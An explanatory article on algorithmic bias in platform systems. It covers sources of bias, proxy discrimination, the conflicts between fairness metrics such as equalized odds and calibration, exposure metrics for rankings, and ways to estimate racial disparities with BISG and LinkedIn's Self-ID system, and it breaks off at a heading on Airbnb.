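# Algorithmic bias on major platforms and how engineers try to reduce it

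## What algorithmic bias is and where it arises on platforms

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an automated system treats or serves groups of people, when there is reason to call those differences unfair. They can arise without anyone intending them. On large platforms, automated systems rank posts, choose who sees an advertisement, suggest people to follow and jobs to apply for, take down content, and answer questions. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers supply many past examples, a program fits a mathematical model to them, and the platform applies that model to new cases.

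Most attention goes to groups defined by a protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability for which the law or company policy restricts unequal treatment. In *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice*, a tutorial for people who build such systems, Holstein, Wallach and colleagues add groups defined by location, interests and subculture, and warn that the groups worth checking depend on the product.

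### The forms it takes

Unequal allocation of opportunities is the form of algorithmic bias closest to ordinary discrimination. The tutorial's example is a hiring system that ranks women below men for technical jobs. Holstein and colleagues sort harms into five kinds and list this one system under four of them, so the forms overlap a good deal in practice.

A system can also work less well for some people. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image-recognition software, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cite a test in which software trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

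Creators and sellers face unequal exposure. A little-known musician may suit a listener as well as a star does but almost never appear in the recommendations. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how items that are already popular gain the most from the extra exposure that recommendations provide. When one group's creators are mostly newer or smaller than the rest, this raises the question of whether the platform treats groups fairly.

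Moderation errors can also affect some communities more than others. Suresh and Guttag describe a project in which Patton and colleagues hired people from the community to interpret Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. General-purpose language software misread the posts, and some phrases that looked like threats were lyrics by a local rapper. A moderation filter with the same fault would delete harmless posts from one community more often than from others, though Patton's project was research, not a platform's moderation system.

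The last form of bias is stereotyped or missing representation, which is the hardest to count. An image search for "CEO" that fills its first page with white men reinforces a stereotype, even though no one directly loses a job. Suresh and Guttag call this representational harm and distinguish it from allocative harm, in which people lose opportunities or resources. One output can cause both. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for African American names disproportionately brought up ads about criminal records. Such ads are insulting in themselves, and they could also lead a lender who sees them to refuse someone a loan.

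### Statistical bias and unfairness

Statisticians use "bias" in another sense, which people often confuse with unfairness. An estimate is statistically biased if its average differs from the true value. A delivery app whose predicted arrival times are four minutes too early on average is biased in this sense, though it treats no group unfairly. Measurement can show that a system produces different results for different people, but calling that difference unfair also requires an argument that it is unjustified.

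In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) ask whether search results for "CEO" should match that figure. Results with 5% women would be statistically accurate but might still reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Better data would not have settled the question, because Google had to decide what the results ought to show.

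Research papers also use the term "bias" vaguely and inconsistently, according to *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed over 180 papers on recommender systems (software that chooses and orders the posts, people, jobs or products a user sees). Its own list of seven biases includes unfairness to groups, but also inductive bias, which nobody wants to remove because it consists of the assumptions that engineers deliberately build into a model so that it can generalise from limited examples.

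### One recommendation from start to finish

On a hypothetical job site, a member sees ten recommended openings, the first for a warehouse supervisor. Bias could have entered at any of the steps that put that job first.

The site starts from its logs of who saw each opening, who clicked and who applied. Chen and colleagues stress that such records don't come from an experiment. Members can click only on openings the site showed them, so a missing click may mean that they disliked the opening or that it never appeared. They also click on items at the top of a list partly because of their position. The logs cover only people who use the site, and Suresh and Guttag note that data from smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people. Even a perfectly representative sample has few examples from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the model will tend to be less reliable for that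 group.

Next, someone has to choose how to measure "a good recommendation". The measure could be clicks, applications, interviews, hires or time spent in the job, and these would produce different rankings. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law that reasonable people will disagree about such definitions, and that each one can affect protected groups more or less severely. The choice of measure also determines which fixes can work. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical colleagues. One has a model that misses heart attacks in women because it had too few examples, and she fixes it by collecting more. The other has a model that marks down women's job applications because it learned from human ratings that did the same, so collecting more of those ratings doesn't help him.

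Training adjusts the model until its average error on the logged examples is as small as possible. Engineers want a small average error over every possible pairing of member and opening, but they cannot observe all of those pairings. Chen and colleagues point out that when the logs come from a skewed distribution, the model that fits them best can remain worse than the best achievable model, however many logs there are. Minimising average error also favours large groups. If a career break signals one thing among most members and something else among a minority, a single model will tend to fit the majority's pattern. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that shrinking a model can also widen gaps in performance, because its limited capacity goes to the most frequent features.

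The trained model gives each job opening a score, and the site sorts openings by score. An opening that scores 0.70 always ranks below one that scores 0.71, and the lower position gets less attention. The site ranks candidates the same way when a recruiter searches for them, so a slight difference in average score between two groups can become a large difference in who gets seen.

The team tests the model before release, but an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of members, and the model is wrong about 40% of them and 3% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still below 5%. Something similar happened with commercial face-analysis software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that it performed much worse on dark-skinned women, who appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common public test sets. Developers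 who relied on those sets were unlikely to notice the problem.

After release, people use a system in ways its engineers did not plan, and on people the test data may not represent. A recruiter, for example, might treat a score meant for ranking candidates as a verdict on a candidate. Suresh and Guttag document a case from criminal justice, where courts used tools built to predict reoffending to help decide how long sentences should be.

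The member's reaction then goes into the logs for the next round of training, creating a feedback loop in which the system's past choices shape the data it learns from next. *Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation* (2020) describes this loop in music, where popular artists get recommended more, collect more plays, and so look even more popular in the data. Some of the skew comes from outside the system because listeners like certain artists more, so an even distribution isn't to be expected. But the logs do not separate taste from past exposure. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) adopts one formal test for this problem, which is whether the pattern of past exposure affects the rankings the model would reach with unlimited data. A model that passes may still rank badly for other reasons.

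*Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation of the feedback loop on MovieLens1M, a public set of film ratings. The simulation ran three algorithms over repeated rounds. One matches users with similar tastes, one learns which of two films a user would prefer, and one recommends the most popular films. The average popularity of the recommended films started at a different level for each algorithm but kept rising for all three. The paper's author warns that a majority's tastes could eventually crowd out a minority's. The simulation is good evidence that the loop can occur, but it doesn't show much about how fast the loop runs on a live platform, where people also search for films themselves, get bored and hear about films from friends.

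### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

Deleting sex or race from the data rarely helps reduce bias, because other data carry the same information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses "proxy" for a feature that correlates with a protected class and can lead to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The problem is older than machine learning. In the US case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the employer required a high-school diploma for higher positions. The diploma had little to do with the work, and the requirement discriminated against black employees.

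An invented example shows how a model can learn to use a proxy that no one specified. In a dataset of 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, past recruiters interviewed 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Engineers delete the column for sex, but another column records attendance at a women's college. Of the 100 women who attended, 20 got an interview, the same 20% rate as for women overall, compared with 580 of the other 1,900 applicants, or about 31%. A model trained to predict interviews will therefore score applicants from the college lower, though attending it has no bearing on the job. If the model also has first names, clubs, career breaks and phrasing, its predictions will move closer to the 20% for women and 40% for men that it would have produced with the deleted column.

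Deleting the proxies too is hard because some of them are useful for prediction. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would soon quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because housing in the United States is racially segregated, distance can also correlate with race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies continued to use it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway. They class this as a problem of models that are "too good", because the prediction is accurate but acting on it perpetuates an existing inequality. Better data would make the prediction more accurate without removing the inequality.

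The law also places conflicting demands on companies. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone points out that a company must ignore protected categories to avoid treating people differently because of them, but must consider those categories to avoid disparate impact, the US legal concept related to indirect discrimination. Cofone proposes altering the training data before the model learns from it.

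### Who deals with it inside a company

A product manager decides what a feature is for and, often, what counts as success. Product engineers build, train and release the model. Data teams collect, clean and label the examples. Lawyers advise on which attributes the company may hold and use, and on the risk of discrimination claims. Some companies also have a responsible AI team, which goes by various names and advises product teams on fairness and related risks.

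These people need different reasons to care, and Holstein and colleagues list several: a product that serves more people, social responsibility and public image, the law, and competition. Their survey of 267 practitioners suggests that practical effort often goes into the data. About 65% had a say in collecting or curating data, and of those who had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had focused on gathering more training data. Academic work has mostly taken the data as given and adjusted the model. Gathering more data seems right when the dataset has too few examples from a group, but when the labels themselves are prejudiced, it repeats the prejudice, as in the job ratings example.

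### How the concept developed

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard early definition, which calls a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This excludes random errors and consistent errors that lead to no unfair outcome. They sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the setting in which people come to use a system. One of their examples was a program that correctly applied the British Nationality Act, including a rule that counted a man as the father of his legitimate children only. The bias came from the law, but the program would have kept applying the rule even after a repeal.

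In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), Barocas and Selbst extended the subject to systems that derive their rules from data. Discrimination in these systems is usually unintentional, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. They also saw a weakness in US employment law, because an employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that it predicts performance at work, and data mining is designed to find such predictors.

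Suresh and Guttag were responding to the catch-all explanation that "the data is biased". Their 2019 version named six sources of harm, from the state of the world to the way people use the finished system, and the 2021 revision added a seventh for choices made in training. They formalize the process as a chain of functions that draw the sample, turn real qualities into recorded measurements, fit the model, evaluate it and convert its output into a decision. A repair has to change the function at fault. Collecting more data, for example, changes the sampling but does not correct a bad measurement. They declined to publish a checklist of fixes because it would suggest that general solutions exist.

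The US standards agency NIST argues for looking beyond the development process when examining algorithmic bias. It calls existing remedies vital but says human and institutional causes are also significant and currently overlooked.

Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, dispute the view that algorithms make civil rights law harder to enforce. They argue that the reasons behind a human gatekeeper's unequal decisions are nearly impossible to isolate, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and a tester can measure its biases under controlled conditions. This helps anyone who can run the system and knows which group each person belongs to, but outsiders often can't run it, and many of the product teams that Holstein and colleagues studied didn't know people's group membership.

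## Fairness metrics and why they cannot all be met

To check a system for bias, engineers need a quantity they can compare between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, and most of the common ones are calculated from four counts. For a classifier that decides which posts to remove, these are the number of rule-breaking posts it removes (true positives), harmless posts it removes (false positives), rule-breaking posts it leaves up (false negatives) and harmless posts it leaves up (true negatives).

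In symbols, Y is 1 when a post really breaks the rules and 0 when it doesn't, Ŷ is 1 when the classifier removes it, and A is the author's group. Many classifiers first give each post a score S and then remove the posts above a cut-off. P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is the share of group a's posts that the classifier removes, and anything else after the bar narrows down which posts count. For two groups a and b, the main metrics are:

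- Demographic parity: both groups receive the decision at the same rate. P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b).
- Equal opportunity: among people who merit the favourable decision, both groups receive it at the same rate. If 1 stands for the favourable outcome, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=b).
- Equalized odds: the same equality holds for Y=0 as well as Y=1, so both kinds of error are equally common in the two groups.
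- Predictive parity: a positive decision is equally likely to be right in both groups. P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=b).
- Calibration: a given score means the same likelihood in both groups. P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, A=b) for every score s.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, using 1 for a good outcome such as repaying a loan. In moderation, 1 usually means removing a post, which is bad for its author. The favourable decision is to leave the post up, and people whose posts are harmless deserve that decision, so equal opportunity here means equal false positive rates. A team that copies the formula without checking what 1 means will measure the wrong rate.

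Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity. A lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. And when base rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor fails it. Demographic parity has the practical advantage that it can be checked without knowing the true outcomes, which is why many legal frameworks rely on it, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026). The US four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to employment law, is a loose version. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

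Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, although the two criteria look alike. Suppose a platform gives every post a 0.6 or 0.9 probability of breaking its rules, these probabilities are accurate for both groups, and it removes everything above 0.5. If half of one group's posts score 0.9, 75% of the removals in that group are correct. If only a tenth of the other group's posts score 0.9, 63% of the removals in that group are correct.

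### Where the conflict comes from

Four quantities describe one group's posts and how the classifier handles them. The base rate, p, is the share of the group's posts that break the rules. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier removes. Precision, or the positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of removed posts that break the rules. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the classifier removes.

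Out of N posts, pN break the rules, and the classifier removes TPR × pN of them. For each correct removal it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a precision of 0.8, for example, that is one wrong removal for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong removals, and dividing by the (1−p)N harmless posts gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a classifier has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it makes no wrong removals or catches nothing.

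Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each, and the classifier has the same precision and recall in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 500 | 200 |
| Harmless posts | 500 | 800 |
| Correct removals | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong removals | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The classifier's removals are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and it misses the same share of rule-breaking posts in each. But a harmless post from group A is four times as likely to be removed as one from group B. The classifier also fails demographic parity, because it removes 50% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's.

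The team could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. If precision stays at 0.8, recall in group A has to fall to 0.2, leaving up 400 rule-breaking posts instead of 100. If recall stays at 0.8, precision in group A has to rise to about 0.94, which requires a better classifier and breaks predictive parity. The team could instead close the gap by wrongly removing 160 of group B's posts rather than 40, but this levelling down makes group B worse off without helping group A.

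All of this assumes the labels are correct. If reviewers misread group A's slang, some of the 500 "rule-breaking" posts were harmless, and the base rate is wrong. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled their data to equalise base rates. The usual metrics then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from audit studies.

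The best-known clash between these metrics concerned COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any cut-off with predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the argument to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold.

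Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without using a cut-off. They showed that no score can meet three conditions at once unless the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. First, the score must be strictly calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positives. Second, positives must have the same average score in both groups. On an advertising platform, for example, women who want to see a given ad should get the same average predicted interest as men who want to see it. Third, negatives must also have the same average score in both groups.

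The proof is short enough to give, in a form close to Smola and Smola's. Let m₁ be the average score of positives and m₀ the average score of negatives, the same in both groups by assumption. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p·m₁ + (1−p)·m₀ in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

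Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for much the same reason. A group's removal rate is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. Equalized odds gives two groups the same TPR and FPR, so their removal rates differ by (p_a − p_b)(TPR − FPR). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or the classifier removes harmless posts at the same rate as rule-breaking ones, making it no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre advise checking base rates before relying on demographic parity.

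Some fairness metrics can be met together. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common metrics and found 12 combinations that a classifier can satisfy but that cannot be extended with another of the six. Seven are pairs and five are triples.

### How much room is left

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners usually accept a gap of a few percentage points instead of requiring exact equality, and that the theorem is then much less restrictive. The paper counts the possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision for two groups. With a tolerance of 5 points on each metric, many combinations were available as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

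The base rates in the moderation example differ by 30 points, but a better classifier would still keep the false positive rates within 5 points of each other. With a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.8 in both groups, those rates would be 6.0% and 1.5%. Users in group A who write harmless posts would still be four times as likely to have them removed. Whether this counts as approximately fair depends on whether the team looks at the difference or the ratio. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, so the disagreement is about how close an approximation is good enough.

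Bell and colleagues also took 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets and searched for any selection of people that would meet the tolerances. They often found one, but on one Ukrainian school exam no selection worked, even though the base rates for girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points. The tests are good evidence that fair selections often exist, but much weaker evidence that training a model would produce them, because the search used the true outcomes, which a real model doesn't have when it makes its predictions.

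Two papers from 2026 say more precisely what fairness costs. Smola and Smola prove that, for a yes-or-no decision,

TPR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_a − p_b|

in each group, where ε is the gap in selection rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. In the moderation example, TPR − FPR is 0.75 in group B, so ε + ρ must be at least 0.225. The actual figure is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, twice the minimum. The bound leaves a lot of room for improvement, though the available data may not allow a classifier that uses it. The same paper proves that passing a finite checklist of metrics never certifies fairness, because some other criterion will fail whenever the groups' data differ. That seems a very demanding standard, since the criterion that fails may be one that nobody cares about.

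*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) presents a method for achieving predictive parity when calibrated scores fail to provide it. The method finds the most accurate decision rule that has equal precision in both groups and an equal share of positives among the people it rejects. On FICO credit scores, the most accurate unconstrained rule had an accuracy of 88.2%, with a precision of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers. The fair rule had a precision of 0.91 for both groups and an accuracy of 86.8%. On census income data, accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points. The method can also pick, among all the rules that meet the constraint, the one closest to equalized odds. It needs to know each person's group, and it usually has to decide some cases at random, which could be hard to explain to the people affected. With more than two groups, a rule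 that meets the constraint exactly may not exist.

A fairness gap in a live system may not result from a trade-off. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows that a deliberate search among equally accurate models can find considerably fairer ones. However, *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) extends the impossibility results to regression and generative models, where earlier theory offered little guidance.

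A different reply is that the formulas frame the problem too narrowly. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes looking at the social relations and structures behind unequal base rates, and deciding case by case whether a formal metric is appropriate. In moderation, this might lead a platform to invest in fast appeals, which would not make the metrics compatible but would reduce the harm of a wrong removal to the person who posted.

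### Metrics for rankings

Feeds, search results and job recommendations rank items instead of accepting or rejecting them. A post with a predicted 0.6 chance of a click may rank first or fiftieth, depending on the other posts. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) gives two reasons why ranking differs from classification: only one item can be first, and users look more at the top.

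Exposure measures the attention an item gets. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) defines it as the sum, over all positions j, of the probability that the item appears at j times the share of users who look at j. A common estimate of that share is 1/log₂(1+j), which gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The paper's example has six job applicants. Employers find the three men relevant with probabilities 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women with probabilities 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three positions, which gives the women 45% less exposure on average. (The paper gives 30%, which doesn't match the relative difference calculated from its formula.) Singh and Joachims add that the small gap in relevance could itself come from 3% of employers being biased.

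A site could give both groups equal average exposure, or exposure in proportion to relevance, which would give the women about 4% less. Equal exposure ignores relevance, so the rule would produce the same ranking even if the women's relevance were close to zero, and roughly every second result would then be useless. Proportional exposure avoids this but depends on the relevance estimates, including any bias in them. Either way, the site has to vary the order from one viewing to the next, because two equally good applicants can't share a position. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a version that evens out attention over a series of rankings.

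Pairwise accuracy is closer to equal opportunity. It is the probability that an item the user clicked ranked above a relevant item the user didn't click. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares this probability between groups of items and shows why the type of pair matters. Suppose there are three items in group A and three in group B. The user clicks A1 when the ranking is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and clicks B1 when the ranking is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Both clicked items ranked above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is the same. But A1 ranked above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranked above none of them.

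Beutel and colleagues found that items outside a small sensitive subgroup had an 8.3% advantage in overall pairwise accuracy on a production recommender. In pairs with one item from each group, the advantage was 35.6%. To keep position from distorting the clicks, they showed random pairs of relevant items in positions two and three, in random order. They also proved that calibration doesn't guarantee pairwise fairness. A model that gives every item its group's average click rate is calibrated for each group, yet it ranks every item from one group above every item from the other.

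Teams also have to decide how far down the list to measure. Suppose a list of ten men and ten women puts men in the top two places and the bottom eight. Over the whole list, the women's exposure is only about 3% lower than the men's by the usual estimate, but a recruiter who reads two profiles sees no women. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, contrasts exposure metrics, which let lower positions make up for higher ones, with stricter tests that a ranking must pass at every position. It also finds no agreed definition of exposure. A sensible choice would reflect how far users look, but *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) reports that work on exposure had mostly covered full-length lists, and that most of the few methods for top results used demographic parity and ignored merit.

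These metrics measure fairness to the people and items being ranked. Fairness to viewers needs separate checks, because a job site could give every employer fair exposure and still show the better-paid jobs mostly to men. Beutel and colleagues suggest computing each pairwise metric separately for each group of viewers. For advertising, Meta's impression variance compares the people who saw an ad with the people who were eligible to see it.

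### Choosing a metric

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about how to settle the conflict. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics for decisions, outcomes and groups even though one seems fair and the other doesn't, so any metric based only on those statistics gives both the same result. Smola and Smola think the choice of metric depends on the setting. In their view, courts may have most reason to equalise errors, and employers to select people from each group at the same rate. LinkedIn chose predictive parity.

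In the moderation example, someone who worries most about removing harmless posts would equalise the false positive rates, while someone more worried about leaving threats up would protect recall, perhaps because those threats may target people in group A. The team can use the identity to calculate how many posts each choice would wrongly remove or leave up, but it still has to decide which errors to accept.

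## Measuring bias without knowing users' race or gender

To calculate any group fairness metric, a team needs to know which group each person belongs to, but platforms often lack this information. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews with 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness, most of them at for-profit technology companies. Almost all described missing demographic data as a significant barrier.

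Almost every company that collected its own data had data on age and gender, but few outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services had data on race. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, gives special protection to data on race but not to data on gender or age, and its principles also guided many legal teams in the United States. US law requires mortgage lenders to record race and nearly forbids recording it for other kinds of credit. One product manager in social media said that whenever the team assesses a system, people ask "Where's race?" Another interviewee's team put gender first because it had the data.

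### Inferring race from surname and address

The standard workaround in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories. It needs only a surname, a location and public census tables. For race r, surname s and location g,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that location. The sum runs over all categories so that the probabilities add up to 1.

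In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. A postcode is home to 2 of every 100,000 White Americans, 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 others. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its postcode figure gives 1.2, 3.5 and 0.2, and dividing each result by their total, 4.9, gives the probabilities. A resident with that surname has a 71% chance of being Black, 24% of being White and 4% of being neither, although White was the most likely group based on the surname alone.

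BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain et al., 2024), a LinkedIn paper, gives the counterexample that Asian Americans called Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their names, so BISG's errors tend to correlate with race.

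*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) measured BISG's errors on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. It labelled a person Black or White when BISG gave that group a probability above 50%, the same cut-off Meta's ad system uses.

| | Actually Black | Actually White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 50% | 47% | 3% |
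| Labelled White | 14% | 82% | 3% |

Even with the cut-off raised to 70%, White people made up 38% of those labelled Black. If BISG's probabilities had been accurate for this sample, that share would have been at most 30%. Other researchers have found the probabilities generally well calibrated, including on North Carolina voters, so the error seems to depend a lot on the sample and the set-up. Imana and colleagues advise anyone using BISG to measure its error for their own location.

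### How wrong labels change the measured gap

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 20% of Black users' harmless posts and 10% of White users'. If half the people labelled Black are White, and 15% of those labelled White are Black, the measured rates will be 15% and 11.5%, so the measured gap will be 3.5 points instead of 10. This assumes that the platform treats mislabelled people like everyone else in their true group. If it doesn't, the measured gap can also be too large. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes overstated disparities and sometimes understated them, though it could still help show their direction.

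Analysts can avoid a cut-off by weighting each user by the probability of belonging to each group. The resident in the example would count as 0.71 of a Black user and 0.24 of a White one. But two neighbours with the same surname, one Black and one White, get identical weights. If the platform treats them differently because of race, weighting counts both outcomes equally towards each group's average and misses the difference. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows that with two groups, weighting understates the gap whenever one group has the higher rate at every combination of surname and location. The paper tests this on North Carolina's voter file, where the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points and the most popular BISG method estimated it at 24.1.

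A correction called BIRDiE compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 90% of people with one surname are Black and 10% are White, and the proportions are reversed for another surname. If the platform wrongly removes 19% of harmless posts from the first group and 11% from the second, the only rates that fit are 20% for Black users and 10% for White users. BIRDiE does this statistically over many surnames, and it estimated the party registration gap at 48.5 points. It assumes that surname doesn't affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That is plausible for party registration, but it fails where people discriminate by name.

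Measuring bias is harder for outside auditors, because weighting requires data on individuals and ad platforms give them only totals. Imana and colleagues use voters whose race is known to estimate how often inferred race labels are wrong, then adjust the totals accordingly. In simulations with a target audience of 10,000, this correction revealed skews that cut delivery to Black users by roughly 8% to 26%, which auditors would have missed using uncorrected labels. The method has not yet been tested on real ads, and it does not account for uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

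Two papers propose ways to improve the labels. When a surname is missing from the census table, BISG typically falls back on location alone. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) estimates the surname's racial make-up from embeddings, which represent similar names with similar lists of numbers. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table with lists of names for each group. This could help in countries that publish no such table, where standard BISG can't be used. Better labels won't remove the weighting problem, though, and *ℓBISG* suggests combining its probabilities with BIRDiE.

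### Asking members

LinkedIn invites members to state their race and other traits in a voluntary survey called Self-ID. This avoids the errors of guessing race, but Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that the survey covers race for only about 6% of US members, and those who answer are not a random sample. In an earlier LinkedIn analysis of Self-ID answers, 34.6% of White respondents and 33.4% of Black respondents held senior roles. Badrinarayanan and colleagues estimated the same shares at 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. The gap between White and Black members is similar in both analyses, but survey respondents seem to be considerably more senior than members in general. The second gap may also be too small, because it comes from weighted BISG probabilities, which are estimates of race based on surname and location.

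Low coverage matters most for small groups. If 500 of a product's users belong to some group and 6% of them answer, the team has data on only 30 people. A true error rate of 10% could easily show up as 3% or 20%. Combining traits makes this worse by dividing users into smaller groups. Andrus and colleagues calculate that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 groups.

Self-reporting can include non-binary people, while guessing gender from first names usually sorts them into one of two genders. But the answers still need interpretation. One interviewee's platform offered "male", "female", "unknown" and "custom gender". The interviewee warned that "custom gender" doesn't simply mean non-binary, and that "unknown" includes both people who declined to answer and people who never responded.

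LinkedIn considered correcting the survey statistically for who chose to answer, but didn't trust the result enough to base decisions on it. It also rejected inferring race from members' affiliations, because it didn't want to assign anyone a race. Its eventual system combines Self-ID with BISG and encrypts the measurement:

1. The responsible AI team changes about 5% of the Self-ID answers at random, so that no answer is certain to be true. It adds BISG probabilities for other members and lowers any probability above 0.825.
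2. That team and the product team each encrypt their own data, and then each encrypts the other's member IDs a second time. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference to the result, so the same member has the same scrambled ID in both tables, and the system can match the rows without revealing who they are.
3. The system adds up the encrypted results, weighted by the race probabilities, and the product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

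Nobody at LinkedIn sees a member's identity, estimated race and test result together, and members can opt out. However, encryption doesn't correct wrong race labels, and the random changes make the groups slightly less distinct. LinkedIn listed correcting for that noise as future work.

### Perceived race at Airbnb

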